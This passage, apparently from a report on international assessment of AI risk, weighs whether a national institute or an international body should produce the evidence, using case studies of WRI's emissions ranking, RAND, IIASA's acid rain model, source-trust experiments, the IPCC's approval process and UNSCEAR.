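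Forecasts carry a related risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can lead states to think a race is more decisive than it is, and so to take needless risks. Their example was the excitement about language models in 2023, when they could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. The example is less convincing now that the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But if that forecast is wrong, it could also lead states to take needless risks.

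Neither model covers evidence about the danger itself, because both assume that every team already knows exactly how much risk it runs at each level of safety. Real developers don't know this. An analyst who showed them that a precaution required little sacrifice, or that a disaster was likelier than they thought, might make them more careful without revealing who was ahead.

### Is the problem only between two countries?

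The UN Panel found that AI supercomputing is heavily concentrated in the United States and China. If no other country can build the most capable models, perhaps the important questions are for those two alone. They agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, where they could exchange evidence without involving anyone else.

Wallsten would reply that AI is not a contest between two superpowers. RAND's strategists developed their ideas for two main players who could roughly observe each other's weapons, and the game theory of the 1950s could model little more than that. AI involves dozens of states, thousands of companies and many independent programmers. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and running a model costs far less than training one. France has the developer Mistral, and the United Arab Emirates has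 its Falcon models.

This is more convincing about the effects of AI than about the race. Most of those dozens of states could skip every safety precaution and still not overtake the leaders. Trager and colleagues observed in 2023 that knowledge of how to build frontier systems was spreading, but the UN Panel's figures suggest that the means to build them remain concentrated. A third serious competitor would still matter, because the danger in the race model grows as teams join, so someone would need to notice such a competitor emerging.

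Australia was not racing any other country, but it has an interest in knowing what American agents are doing. It would not learn this from a private exchange between Washington and Beijing.

Even a question that concerns only the United States and China crosses a border. So the objection doesn't refute premise 1, but it does narrow what follows from it. For questions about the race, an institution that both Americans and Chinese trusted might be enough, even if the other 190 or so countries had no part in it.

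### Weather forecasts

The other objection is that an institution can analyse questions that cross borders and still belong to a single country. Weather crosses borders too, yet Britain's Met Office and the US National Weather Service each run forecasts for the whole planet. They can do this because countries exchange observations through the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency that sets common rules for taking and sending them but leaves the forecasting to others. Similarly, a national institute could analyse AI everywhere if other countries sent it comparable data.

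The strongest objection to the comparison with weather is that weather data is unusually easy to share. In peacetime a country loses little by telling its neighbours the air pressure, and it gets better forecasts in return. During the Second World War the combatants encrypted their weather reports, because the same readings could help an enemy plan an air raid. Evidence about AI in 2026 is closer to the wartime case, since companies and governments both see an advantage in keeping it to themselves. AI also differs from weather in that states and companies may speed up when they learn that a rival is gaining on them.

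This reply shows that the exchange of AI data would be hard to arrange, and that an international body would probably have to set the common methods. It doesn't show that the same body must do the analysis. In weather forecasting, both national and international bodies produce forecasts. Some of the best global ones come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body in England that works alongside the national services.

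Anyone can check a weather forecast the next day, so after years of accurate forecasts, a farmer in Kenya can rely on a British one without having any opinion about Britain. A forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027 gets tested only once, probably after governments have had to act on it. Until then, readers abroad have little to go on except the argument, the evidence they can see, and what they think of the people who made it.

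## Whether evidence produced in one country is trusted in another

Premise 2 is that countries discount evidence from another country's institution because of who produced it. Such distrust is hard to separate in practice from objections to real mistakes, because people look harder for mistakes in the work of those they distrust.

### A ranking of polluters

In 1990 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington, ranked countries by their net emissions of greenhouse gases. Brazil, China and India came third, fourth and fifth, behind the United States and the Soviet Union. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE) in Delhi, called the ranking a case of "environmental colonialism" in their 1991 reply, *Global Warming in an Unequal World*.

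The main dispute was over how to divide credit among countries for the gases that nature absorbs. Oceans and forests take up a large part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and chemical reactions in the air remove most of the methane, so only the remainder builds up. WRI reduced every country's emissions of a gas by the same percentage, so a country that emitted twice as much also got credit for twice as much absorption. Agarwal and Narain instead divided the absorption among countries in proportion to population, because they thought everyone had an equal claim to it.

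In a hypothetical world of two countries, North has 20 million people and emits 80 million tonnes of a gas, while South has 80 million people and emits 20 million tonnes. Nature absorbs half of the total, or 50 million tonnes. WRI's rule and the Indian rule use these same measurements but divide the absorption differently. WRI's rule divides it in proportion to emissions, which leaves net emissions of 40 million tonnes for North and 10 million for South, so South is responsible for 20% of the build-up. The Indian rule divides it by population, which gives South's people a claim to 40 million tonnes of absorption. They use only half of that, so South is responsible for none of the build-up and North for all of it.

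The real figures moved the same way. India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* reports that China's share fell from 6.4% under WRI's method to 0.57% under CSE's, while the developed countries' share rose from 52.6% to 67%. Better data on average annual deforestation then raised the developed countries' share to 78.5%. So a little over half of the rise in their share came from the accounting rule, and the rest came from a disagreement about deforestation data.

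Better measurement could settle the disagreement about forests, but not the one about the rule, which is about fairness. A reader could easily have taken WRI's ranking for a measurement and missed that it also depended on someone's judgement of what was fair.

This is the best case for premise 2, but it does not fit the premise perfectly. WRI was criticised even though it had produced its report with two UN bodies, the Environment Programme and the Development Programme. Nor did critics divide neatly by nationality. *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, published in Down To Earth, a magazine that Agarwal founded, printed excerpts from a later exchange in an academic journal. Daniel Thery, a researcher in France, wrote the contribution headed "WRI global index needs full review". Zhao Songqiao, a Chinese geographer, wrote the one headed "Environmental colonialism: Term too strong",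 although the Indian method had almost cleared China of blame.

Agarwal and Narain could reply in detail because WRI had published its numbers and its method. If WRI had kept its figures confidential, its Indian critics could have objected to the result but not recalculated it. One argument in the later debate was that scientists from developing countries can take little effective part without the data and methods available to analysts in rich countries.

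### Indian officials and international science

Biermann (1999), in *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, found that global environmental assessments had some influence on policy in India, but not much. Global environmental problems were low on India's national agenda, India had little independent capacity to research them, and few experts from developing countries had taken part in the assessments.

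The assessments that Biermann studied came from transnational networks of experts such as the IPCC, yet many in India apparently still regarded them as other people's science. Findings like these are weaker support for international institutions than people sometimes assume, because an institution can be outside any single country and still draw most of its authors from a few rich ones.

Only the shortage of experts from developing countries concerns who produced the evidence. A perfectly balanced panel would still have faced the low priority of the subject. The lack of research capacity also affects trust, because a government without its own specialists cannot check a foreign report and has to decide whether to trust the people who wrote it. With specialists, it can judge the work itself, as CSE did with WRI's ranking.

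Biermann's suggested remedies include more experts from developing countries and more attention to those countries' social and economic conditions. He also wants stronger research capacity in those countries, which would make both national and international evidence easier to use. He prefers a process that adapts over time, like the IPCC, to a single effort like the Global Biodiversity Assessment.

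### RAND and the Soviet Union

RAND is the obvious counterexample to premise 2, since Wallsten believes both sides in the Cold War found its ideas useful. It began as a research project for the US Army Air Forces just after the Second World War. After it became independent, the mathematician John von Neumann encouraged the use of game theory in defence strategy, and RAND's researchers formalised the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Bernard Brodie had already argued that the purpose of armed forces was now to prevent a catastrophic war rather than to win one. Albert Wohlstetter asked the more practical question of whether American bombers would survive a surprise attack on their bases.

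Suppose two rivals each keep 300 bombers on 10 airfields. Ten accurate bombs could destroy either fleet, so in a crisis each side would be tempted to attack first, if only for fear that the other was about to. Now suppose that both move their weapons to submarines that nobody can find. Attacking first would achieve very little, because the victim could still retaliate. A force that can survive an attack and hit back is called a second-strike force, and a situation where neither side gains by attacking first has crisis stability. Each side is therefore safer if the other's weapons are also hard to destroy.

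A Soviet planner could check this argument without trusting RAND. He could put in his own numbers, including secret ones, and see whether it still held. The argument assumes that both sides would rather avoid a war than win one, but a reader can see that assumption and decide whether to accept it.

Wallsten gives no source for his claim that Soviet planners did use it, and some of the public record suggests they did not. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Soviet missile defences would lead the United States to build more missiles. This was second-strike reasoning, because a defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. By McNamara's account, Kosygin was furious and replied that defence was moral and attack immoral.

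Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. This is consistent with Wallsten's claim, but the Soviet government may have reached the same conclusion independently or simply wanted to avoid an expensive competition. As late as 1977, the American historian Richard Pipes argued that Soviet commanders did not accept mutual deterrence and planned to fight and win a nuclear war, though other specialists disagreed. RAND therefore shows that a national institute can produce ideas that suit its country's rival, but it is much weaker evidence that the rival learned them from the institute.

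RAND also made serious mistakes. Wallsten cites Alex Abella's history, *Soldiers of Reason* (2008), which traces some of them to the assumption that people behave predictably and rationally. The worst miscalculations were over Vietnam. RAND greatly influenced policy, but voters could not hold it to account. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how far RAND's elegant theories were from the daily handling of nuclear weapons, where safety depended more on improvised engineering and lessons from near misses. These problems would have been good reasons for anyone, including Americans, to discount RAND's work, and it isn't clear that a foreign board would have corrected them.

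RAND's later decline had more to do with its national base. According to Wallsten, Jean-Loup Samaan's 2012 study attributes the decline partly to how federal funding worked, staff moving between RAND and government, and weaker links with universities.

### An acid rain model for both blocs

In October 1972, scientific organisations from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Its first director was an American, Howard Raiffa, and the first chairman of its council was a Soviet official, Jermen Gvishiani. Its members were academies and similar bodies rather than governments, so when the Reagan administration withdrew American support in the early 1980s, a private learned society, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, could take over the American membership.

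IIASA's best-known product is RAINS, a computer model of acid rain that its researchers began developing in 1984. Sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil can travel hundreds of kilometres and fall on lakes and forests in other countries. In 1985, 21 European and North American countries agreed that each would cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30%. This equal percentage did not reflect where the sulphur lands or how much harm it does there.

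RAINS dealt with this in stages:

1. For each country, it calculated emissions from the fuels the country burned and the pollution controls it used.
2. It estimated how much of each country's sulphur would fall on each part of Europe.
3. It compared the total falling on each area with the area's critical load. *The use of critical loads in emission reduction agreements in Europe* defines this as the most that can fall without raising the probability of damage to forest soils and surface waters.
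4. In "optimization mode", it searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a chosen environmental target.

The last stage can show, surprisingly, that the cheapest way to protect a place is to cut emissions in the country where each tonne costs more to cut. Suppose that 10% of country A's sulphur lands on a vulnerable lake district, but only 2% of country B's does, and that a cut costs €400 a tonne in A and €100 a tonne in B. To keep 10,000 tonnes off the lakes, A would have to cut 100,000 tonnes, costing €40 million, while B would have to cut 500,000 tonnes, costing €50 million.

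Governments used RAINS to negotiate a second sulphur protocol, which they signed in Oslo in June 1994. According to IIASA's *The RAINS Model*, this was the first time a computer model had been central to talks on a major environmental agreement. IIASA is describing its own success, but *Use of Scientific Inputs for Environmental Policy-Making* (1995), which the European Commission's research service lists among its publications, also discusses the model's use in the talks. Bringing sulphur below the critical load everywhere would have cost too much, so the negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap. Several governments then settled for smaller or later cuts than the model had calculated for them.

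Both blocs had reasons to accept RAINS besides IIASA's location. Researchers from East and West had worked on it. Governments supplied national data for the critical loads, and the researchers used a European database only where national data were missing. The figures for how sulphur travels came from a monitoring programme with modelling centres in both Oslo and Moscow. And because the wind in Europe mostly blows from the west, the Soviet Union received a good deal of other countries' pollution and stood to gain from an agreement.

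Officials could also run the model. The book chapter *Acid Rain* describes how a policymaker could choose a country's future energy use, a strategy for controlling pollution and a measure of environmental harm, then see the results. Minimising total cost is a value choice, like WRI's rule, because it ignores who pays. But a government that disliked the target could ask for a different one, and by June 1992 the negotiators had 11 scenarios to discuss.

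Countries could still keep some information secret. The 1979 convention on air pollution, under which member governments negotiated both protocols, let a country report either the emissions from each square of a map or only the amounts crossing its borders. The second option presumably suited a Soviet government that did not want to reveal where its industry was. The system could work without those details because other countries mainly cared about the pollution that crossed the border.

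IVL, the Swedish environmental research institute, credits acid rain with opening a dialogue between East and West and says that scientific results formed the basis of the agreements. That is fair for the 1980s, but the RAINS model had its main success at Oslo, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The case therefore shows that scientists from rival blocs could build a model together and that governments later relied on it, but not how the blocs would have treated its results if the Cold War had continued.

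### Experiments on the public

In a survey experiment, researchers can keep a message the same and change only its source, which no historical case allows. *How can international organizations shape public opinion?* (2020), by the political scientist Brian Greenhill, reports two such experiments on the American public, one about a scheme to reduce deforestation and the other about resettling Syrian refugees. Support from the United Nations moved opinion more than support from prominent international charities or organisations known for technical expertise. This would surprise anyone who thinks expertise matters most. However, the experiments tested endorsements of policies rather than factual evidence, and mostly compared international sources with one another.

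In a different experiment in April 2022, 2,865 American adults received the same four pieces of information about COVID-19, attributed to either the World Health Organization or "public health officials". On average, the source made no clear difference to how much people trusted the information. Republicans seemed to trust it about 0.2 points less on a four-point scale when it came from the WHO. Political independents trusted it more when it came from the WHO, but only if the researchers had also described the organisation's thousands of experts. So people don't automatically trust an international organisation more than their own officials.

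*Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) provides a closer test of Premise 2, which is about foreign officials and institutes. In October 2024, Chaudoin and Lim surveyed 6,742 people in Turkey, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Some read that the United States had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, some read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court (ICC), and a control group read neither.

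Their theory starts with two things about each reader: how likely the reader already thought the accusation was, *p*, and how often the reader remembers the source being right, *a*, or wrong, *b*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new information, the reader's new belief is:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table shows what this gives for three readers and three levels of trust.

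| Belief before the accusation | Source right 1 time in 4 | Source right 2 times in 4 | Source right 3 times in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 57% | 80% | 92% |

If the source is right only half the time, the reader ignores it. If it is usually wrong, the reader's belief moves away from what it says, which Chaudoin and Lim call backlash. Readers also come to trust a source more when it says what they already believed, and less when it contradicts them. Suppose a reader expected the source to be right 75% of the time. If they had thought the accusation only 20% likely, they would afterwards expect the source to be right 69% of the time. If they had thought it 80% likely, that figure would be 78%.

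The results broadly fitted the theory. Overall, the American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia had committed war crimes, less willing to support sanctions, and less trusting of the United States as a source. The ICC's main advantage was that its accusation did not backfire. It generally moved opinion in the intended direction, though often by too little to distinguish from chance, and it increased trust in the ICC.

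This supports premise 2, but an accusation by the US government against its rival is an extreme case. An American research institute that criticised American companies might be trusted more, because it would have less obvious reason to mislead. Chaudoin and Lim cite a similar argument by Terrence Chapman (2007), that countries trust an international body's approval of a policy more when that approval goes against the wishes of the body's powerful members. Foreign sources can also persuade people directly, at least on some subjects. Mattingly and Sundquist (2023), whom Chaudoin and Lim also cite, found that positive Chinese propaganda persuaded Indians, while Chinese attacks on the United States backfired.

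*Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* found that national governments and civil society groups influenced people's views of international organisations more than the organisations' own messages did, and that criticism had more effect than praise. An experiment in Germany, Britain and the United States, reported in *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), also found that governments and civil society groups had more influence than the organisations themselves. An institution outside every country could therefore still lose public trust in any country whose government criticised it. The UN may be somewhat safer than most, since praise and criticism affected views of it less often than views of the International Monetary Fund or the World Trade Organization.

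None of this evidence directly shows what officials would do with a report on AI. Officials have more time than survey respondents and often have specialists to check the evidence. They also have interests to defend, so a negotiator may privately accept a foreign estimate but publicly reject it because it weakens his position. Experiments on officials are rare. Chaudoin and Lim mention one by Morse and Pratt (2025) that included 300 members of global elites, but it tested how accused countries can respond, not whether a national source does worse than an international one. Public opinion still matters to officials because it affects how much they would suffer for relying on an unpopular source.

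### When origin matters for AI

Armstrong's race model came from Oxford, but nobody needs to trust Oxford to use it. An economist in Beijing can repeat the calculation in an afternoon and change any assumption she disagrees with. Analyses of published benchmark scores can also be checked this way, as Fithian showed when he recomputed METR's time horizons. A national institute is at little disadvantage in such work, provided that it publishes everything and its readers have the skills to check it.

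An institution based in one country would be at more of a disadvantage if it ranked countries by their responsibility for harm from AI. It would have to decide whether harm done by an American model counts against the United States, where a company trained it, or against the country where somebody used it. Counting harm where the model was trained would put most of the blame on the United States and China, while counting it where the model was used would spread the blame across the world, including to countries with no say in how the model was made. If an institute in Washington chose to count harm by place of use, it would invite the reply that WRI got from Delhi, however careful its data. It could publish the ranking under both rules, or let users choose, as RAINS let negotiators change the target. It would probably be better still to consult people from the countries concerned before settling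 on the rules, since they are more likely to notice an assumption that works against them.

Evidence is harder to trust across borders when it is secret. An official in Delhi who doubts METR's study of Anthropic cannot do what Agarwal and Narain did, because she cannot see the internal data behind it. She can only ask who METR's staff are, who funds them and what Anthropic let them publish. Moving METR to Geneva would settle few of those questions. Letting an Indian specialist she trusts examine the same evidence would help more. METR could arrange that without leaving California, if Anthropic and American law allowed it.

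## Scientific assessment between governments: the IPCC and two alternatives

Agarwal and Narain complained that an institute in Washington had decided a question of fairness on India's behalf. The IPCC ought to be safer from that complaint, because every government can send specialists to check its drafts and delegates to argue about its wording. But letting delegates argue about wording creates the danger that many countries will bargain over the findings of an institution that has escaped one country's influence, which premise 3 rules out.

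### How the IPCC is organised

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its reviews of climate research are meant to inform policy without recommending any.

Each of the 195 member states has a seat in the plenary, which decides by consensus which reports to produce, when, and on what budget. For each cycle of five to seven years, the plenary elects a bureau of climate experts from every region, including a chair and the co-chairs of three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Group II its impacts and how people can adapt, and Group III ways to cut emissions. Hundreds of unpaid scientists write the reports, and a small secretariat in Geneva runs the meetings. Voluntary contributions to a trust fund pay for the work, and most of the money is spent on helping scientists from developing countries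 take part, according to Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya*.

The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after errors in its 2007 assessment led to an outside review. Members of the bureau now declare their interests every year. A committee looked at the latest forms in February 2026 and found no conflicts, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). The committee's chair is an IPCC vice-chair, so its review is closer to self-regulation than to an audit.

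### One report, from outline to approval

Working Group III's 2014 report on cutting emissions took six years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) gives most of the history:

1. In April 2008 the plenary decided to produce a fifth assessment. Experts drafted chapter outlines at a meeting in Venice in July 2009, and governments discussed them in Bali that October.
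2. Governments and observer organisations nominated authors, and the working group's leaders chose among them. More than 800 authors and review editors, from 85 countries, worked on the assessment as a whole.
3. Experts reviewed the first draft, experts and governments reviewed the second, and governments alone reviewed the last. Working Group III received more than 38,000 comments.
4. In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin and went through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the lead authors in the room.

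In a session like this, delegates propose changes to a sentence, the authors advise whether the new wording still fits the chapters, and the chair moves on once nobody objects. Disputed passages go to smaller groups, some of which meet for days. A co-chair in Berlin introduced a graphic meter that compared the number of words approved with the time available.

Governments approve the summary but only "accept" the chapters it summarises, which means they agree that the chapters give a balanced account without having debated each line. They can therefore cut or reword the summary but not the chapters, and the authors can resist any sentence in the summary that the chapters do not support.

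This protection is incomplete. Governments agree the outlines, so they influence the chapters before anyone has written them. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports that Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, complained after a session in February 2025 that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in the working documents. After governments approve the summary, the authors also have to make the chapters consistent with it, and IPCC (2014) lists these changes for the report on cutting emissions. Gupta, one of that report's coordinating lead authors, believed that government opposition had kept material out of both the full report and the summary.

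### What governments changed in Berlin

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, recorded many of the arguments in Berlin. The table follows five statements from draft to approval.

| Draft statement | Objection or request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in greenhouse gas emissions from 2000 to 2010 | Saudi Arabia and others wanted figures for 1970–2010; Saudi Arabia also wanted "fossil fuels" removed | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 |
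| Energy supply and industry caused about 75% of that decade's growth | Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed singling out two sectors | Energy supply 47%, industry 30%, transport 11%, buildings 3% |
| More than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750 came in the last 40 years, with high confidence | China questioned the confidence, since emissions from forestry are very uncertain | "About half", still with high confidence, but without the totals in tonnes |
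| One climate target would need global cuts of 40–70% by 2050 | Several developing countries called the numbers prescriptive | The numbers stayed, alongside figures for weaker targets |
| Ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry | Germany asked to restore this from an earlier draft | No agreement, so it stayed out |

The first four findings stayed largely intact. Some became longer and duller, and the one on sectors became more precise. The fifth, which compared countries, did not appear.

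The longest dispute was also about comparing countries. The authors had sorted them into the World Bank's four income groups. They told delegates that, of the indicators they had assessed, income was the most important determinant of emissions, and that using four groups kept the countries within each group similar and the groups distinct.

The background to this trouble is the 1992 UN climate convention, which put the heaviest duties on a fixed list of industrialised countries, known as Annex I. Saudi Arabia, China and Brazil were not on the list. But the World Bank classed Saudi Arabia as high-income and China and Brazil as upper-middle-income, and the upper-middle-income group's emissions had almost caught up with the high-income group's. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested that such countries may have feared the income groups would help Annex I governments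 shift some of their responsibility onto others.

The objectors gave other reasons. Inter Press Service's *IPCC Climate Report Calls for “Major Institutional Change”* (2014) describes a Saudi note of "substantial reservation", which nine other countries reportedly signed, including Egypt, India, Malaysia, Qatar and Venezuela. Saudi Arabia argued in the note that a country can move from one income group to another regardless of its emissions per person. Bolivia wrote its own dissent. Other delegates pointed out that income in a single year ignores history. They had a point, since a country that had burned coal for a century could share a group with one that had only recently grown rich. The authors replied that the alternatives would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low.

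After three days the authors offered to keep roughly the same four groups but take the word "income" out of the section, apart from a footnote on method. A number of countries still refused. On the Friday evening the delegates agreed to delete figures showing:

- carbon dioxide emissions by region
- total greenhouse gas emissions by income group
- trends in those emissions by income group
- each income group's carbon dioxide emissions, counted both where they occurred and where people consumed the resulting goods.

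They could not agree on replacement text either, so they cut the paragraphs that went with the figures. One country then suggested pointing readers to the relevant chapters instead. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this, and the references to the two chapter sections that used income groups were also removed.

The last of the deleted figures would have helped some of the objectors. Suppose a factory in China emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide making washing machines, 30 of them from machines exported to Germany. Counting by territory assigns all 100 tonnes to China, while counting by consumption assigns 70 to China and 30 to Germany. Developing countries have often argued that rich countries moved their emissions abroad in this way. Common Dreams (2014) reported that Glen Peters, a Norway-based researcher who studies such emissions, noted that all the material on them had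 been removed from the summary.

The income groups remained in sections 1.3 and 5.3 of the full report and, with figures, in the technical summary, a longer digest that governments had accepted without debating each line. The IPCC printed the technical summary and the approved summary in one volume, *Climate Change 2014* (2014). So the governments could not suppress the evidence, but they kept it out of the pages that ministers and journalists were most likely to read.

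### Does approval weaken the findings?

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) notes that critics accuse the IPCC of being too optimistic about the effects of climate change for the sake of political compromise. Some evidence suggests that the IPCC has been too cautious in projecting these effects. Its 2007 assessment projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea. Satellite measurements later showed the sea rising faster than the IPCC's central projections for the same years.

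It is less clear that governments were to blame. The authors had left out the faster flow of ice because they thought nobody yet knew enough to estimate it. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues reviewed cases like this in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013). They attributed much of the caution to scientists' own habits, since a scientist who raises a false alarm tends to lose more standing than one who is too cautious. A panel that excluded governments could have the same bias.

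Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of the fifth assessment's summaries in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), and found that government review and approval generally made the text longer. This is consistent with Berlin, where governments usually added qualifications and alternative figures to the sentences. It doesn't rebut the charge that governments remove awkward comparisons, because they can cut a summary's most useful graph and still make the summary longer overall.

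Line-by-line scrutiny may even catch some errors. The 2007 assessment's most notorious mistake exaggerated the danger by claiming that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It appeared in a chapter, which governments had accepted without approving each line, and not in the summary.

### Who takes part

In 2018, 44% of the authors chosen for the sixth assessment came from developing countries or countries moving away from planned economies. For the seventh, the figure is just over half, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). India, Saudi Arabia and Panama argue that an even split is still unfair because there are so many developing countries and some are so large.

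Many member countries miss sessions. In Bangkok in March 2026, 106 of the 195 members sent representatives. Some small delegations stayed away because the timetable was not on the provisional agenda, so they missed the debate when other governments insisted on adding it. Delegates from poor countries also often have to leave long sessions before the last decisions.

The IPCC now has more authors from developing countries, but the argument about fairness continues. Thiagarajan Jayaraman, a scientist who represents India at the IPCC, complains that the models it uses to project warming neglect rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' need to develop. Agarwal and Narain had made a similar objection to WRI 35 years earlier, but India can now press it from inside the IPCC and has had some success. The next reports will have chapters on climate finance and on irreversible harm for the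 first time.

### Does approval bind governments?

Defenders of line-by-line approval usually argue that governments find it hard to dispute a text they have agreed to. Pouget and colleagues think that this political commitment helps IPCC findings pass directly into national and international policy, and they recommend a similar process for the UN's work on AI. IPCC findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C. TRT World's *Countries alarmed as US withdrawal delays key UN climate assessment* reports that the IPCC's latest assessment also informed the 2023 agreement among nearly 200 countries to move away from fossil fuels.

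But a government can approve a text and later distance itself from it. In October 2018 the IPCC's members approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it.

Findings can bind a government without line-by-line approval. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court relied partly on an IPCC range of 25–40% for developed countries, which came from a chapter of the 2007 assessment and not from the summary that governments approved line by line. The range seems to have carried weight because the Dutch government had long taken part in the IPCC and did not dispute its science. One case is not conclusive,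 but it suggests that governments might be nearly as committed to findings they had helped to commission and review, even without a final week of negotiating sentences.

### The dispute over the next reports

Governments settled the timetables for the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments with little difficulty, according to IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they failed six times in a row between January 2024 and October 2026 to agree on a timetable for the seventh.

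They disagree about whether the three main reports should be ready for the UN climate conference of November 2028. That conference will hold the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya, among others, want more time. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options that emerged at the October session in Addis Ababa:

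| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would finish all three reports before the conference, but only the report on physical science would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The other two could still reach ministers before they negotiate in November.

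Both sides say they are protecting science from politics. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, argues that a quick process would shut out researchers in poorer countries, who struggle to publish in time for the assessment or to get time off for unpaid IPCC work. Russia's economy ministry says timing the reports to fit a UN conference would threaten the IPCC's independence. On the other side, Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor from Sweden, believes some countries are stalling. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) quotes a letter in which ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island nations blamed "entrenched interests".

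Oil exporters have an obvious motive for delay, and the least developed countries, whose scientists have the fewest resources, are asking for the earlier dates. It is therefore hard to believe that concern for poor countries is the whole reason for seeking delay, though it may well be Kenya's. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports a suggestion from Zambia that might suit both groups: publish in time for the stocktake, but avoid overlapping reviews and give developing countries more support.

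The dispute also delayed the IPCC's 2027 budget. The October session ended without one, and the plenary resumed online on 1 December. Early on 4 December it agreed the budget, which lets work on all the planned reports continue, but it postponed a decision on the timetable until the next in-person session, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). That session is due in Singapore in March 2027.

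### The American withdrawal

The IPCC was already short of money when its largest funder, the United States, left. In February 2025 the Trump administration stopped American government scientists from taking part. On 7 January 2026 it announced that the United States would leave dozens of international organisations (Dennehy, 2026, *Donald Trump's move to quit UN climate treaty risks funding gaps*). The IPCC was one of 66 on the list (Down To Earth, *Trump pulls US out of UN climate treaty*).

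The United States gave the IPCC an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden, but nothing in the first half of 2025. By Wallsten's figures, the IPCC spends $6–8 million a year, so the lost contribution is roughly 21–28% of its spending.

In March 2026 the secretariat projected that the trust fund would be empty by the end of 2028, in the middle of the busiest part of the cycle. South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to increase its own by 150%. Holding more meetings online would save money, but several developing countries object that this would make it harder for them to take part. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes a November open letter in which scientists working on the new reports warned about both the funding and the timetable.

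The IPCC has survived so far. Two months after the announcement, an American, Kate Calvin, was still co-chair of Working Group III. American academics can also still become authors, because observer organisations may nominate people and several American universities are observers. This is encouraging for premise 5, which requires an institution to survive the loss of a major member. But the premise also requires speed, and the IPCC was slow even when its members agreed. The UN Panel, by contrast, has to report on AI every year.

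### Atomic radiation: scientists in the national seats

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) grew out of a dispute over nuclear testing that was at least as bitter as the one over climate. In March 1954 radioactive ash from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll fell on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and several governments called for an end to nuclear tests. The General Assembly set up UNSCEAR in December 1955 to assess what radiation was doing to people and their environment. The United States and Britain supported its creation partly because a scientific inquiry might relieve the pressure on them to stop testing.

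Fifteen states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, each named a scientist as its representative. Governments sent in measurements of radioactivity in air, soil, food and human bone. The committee recommended common methods so that these measurements could be compared, then estimated the doses people were receiving and the harm that might follow. Its members argued over the drafts in detail, but the General Assembly did not negotiate the text afterwards, so governments had to leave most of the wording to the scientists they had chosen.

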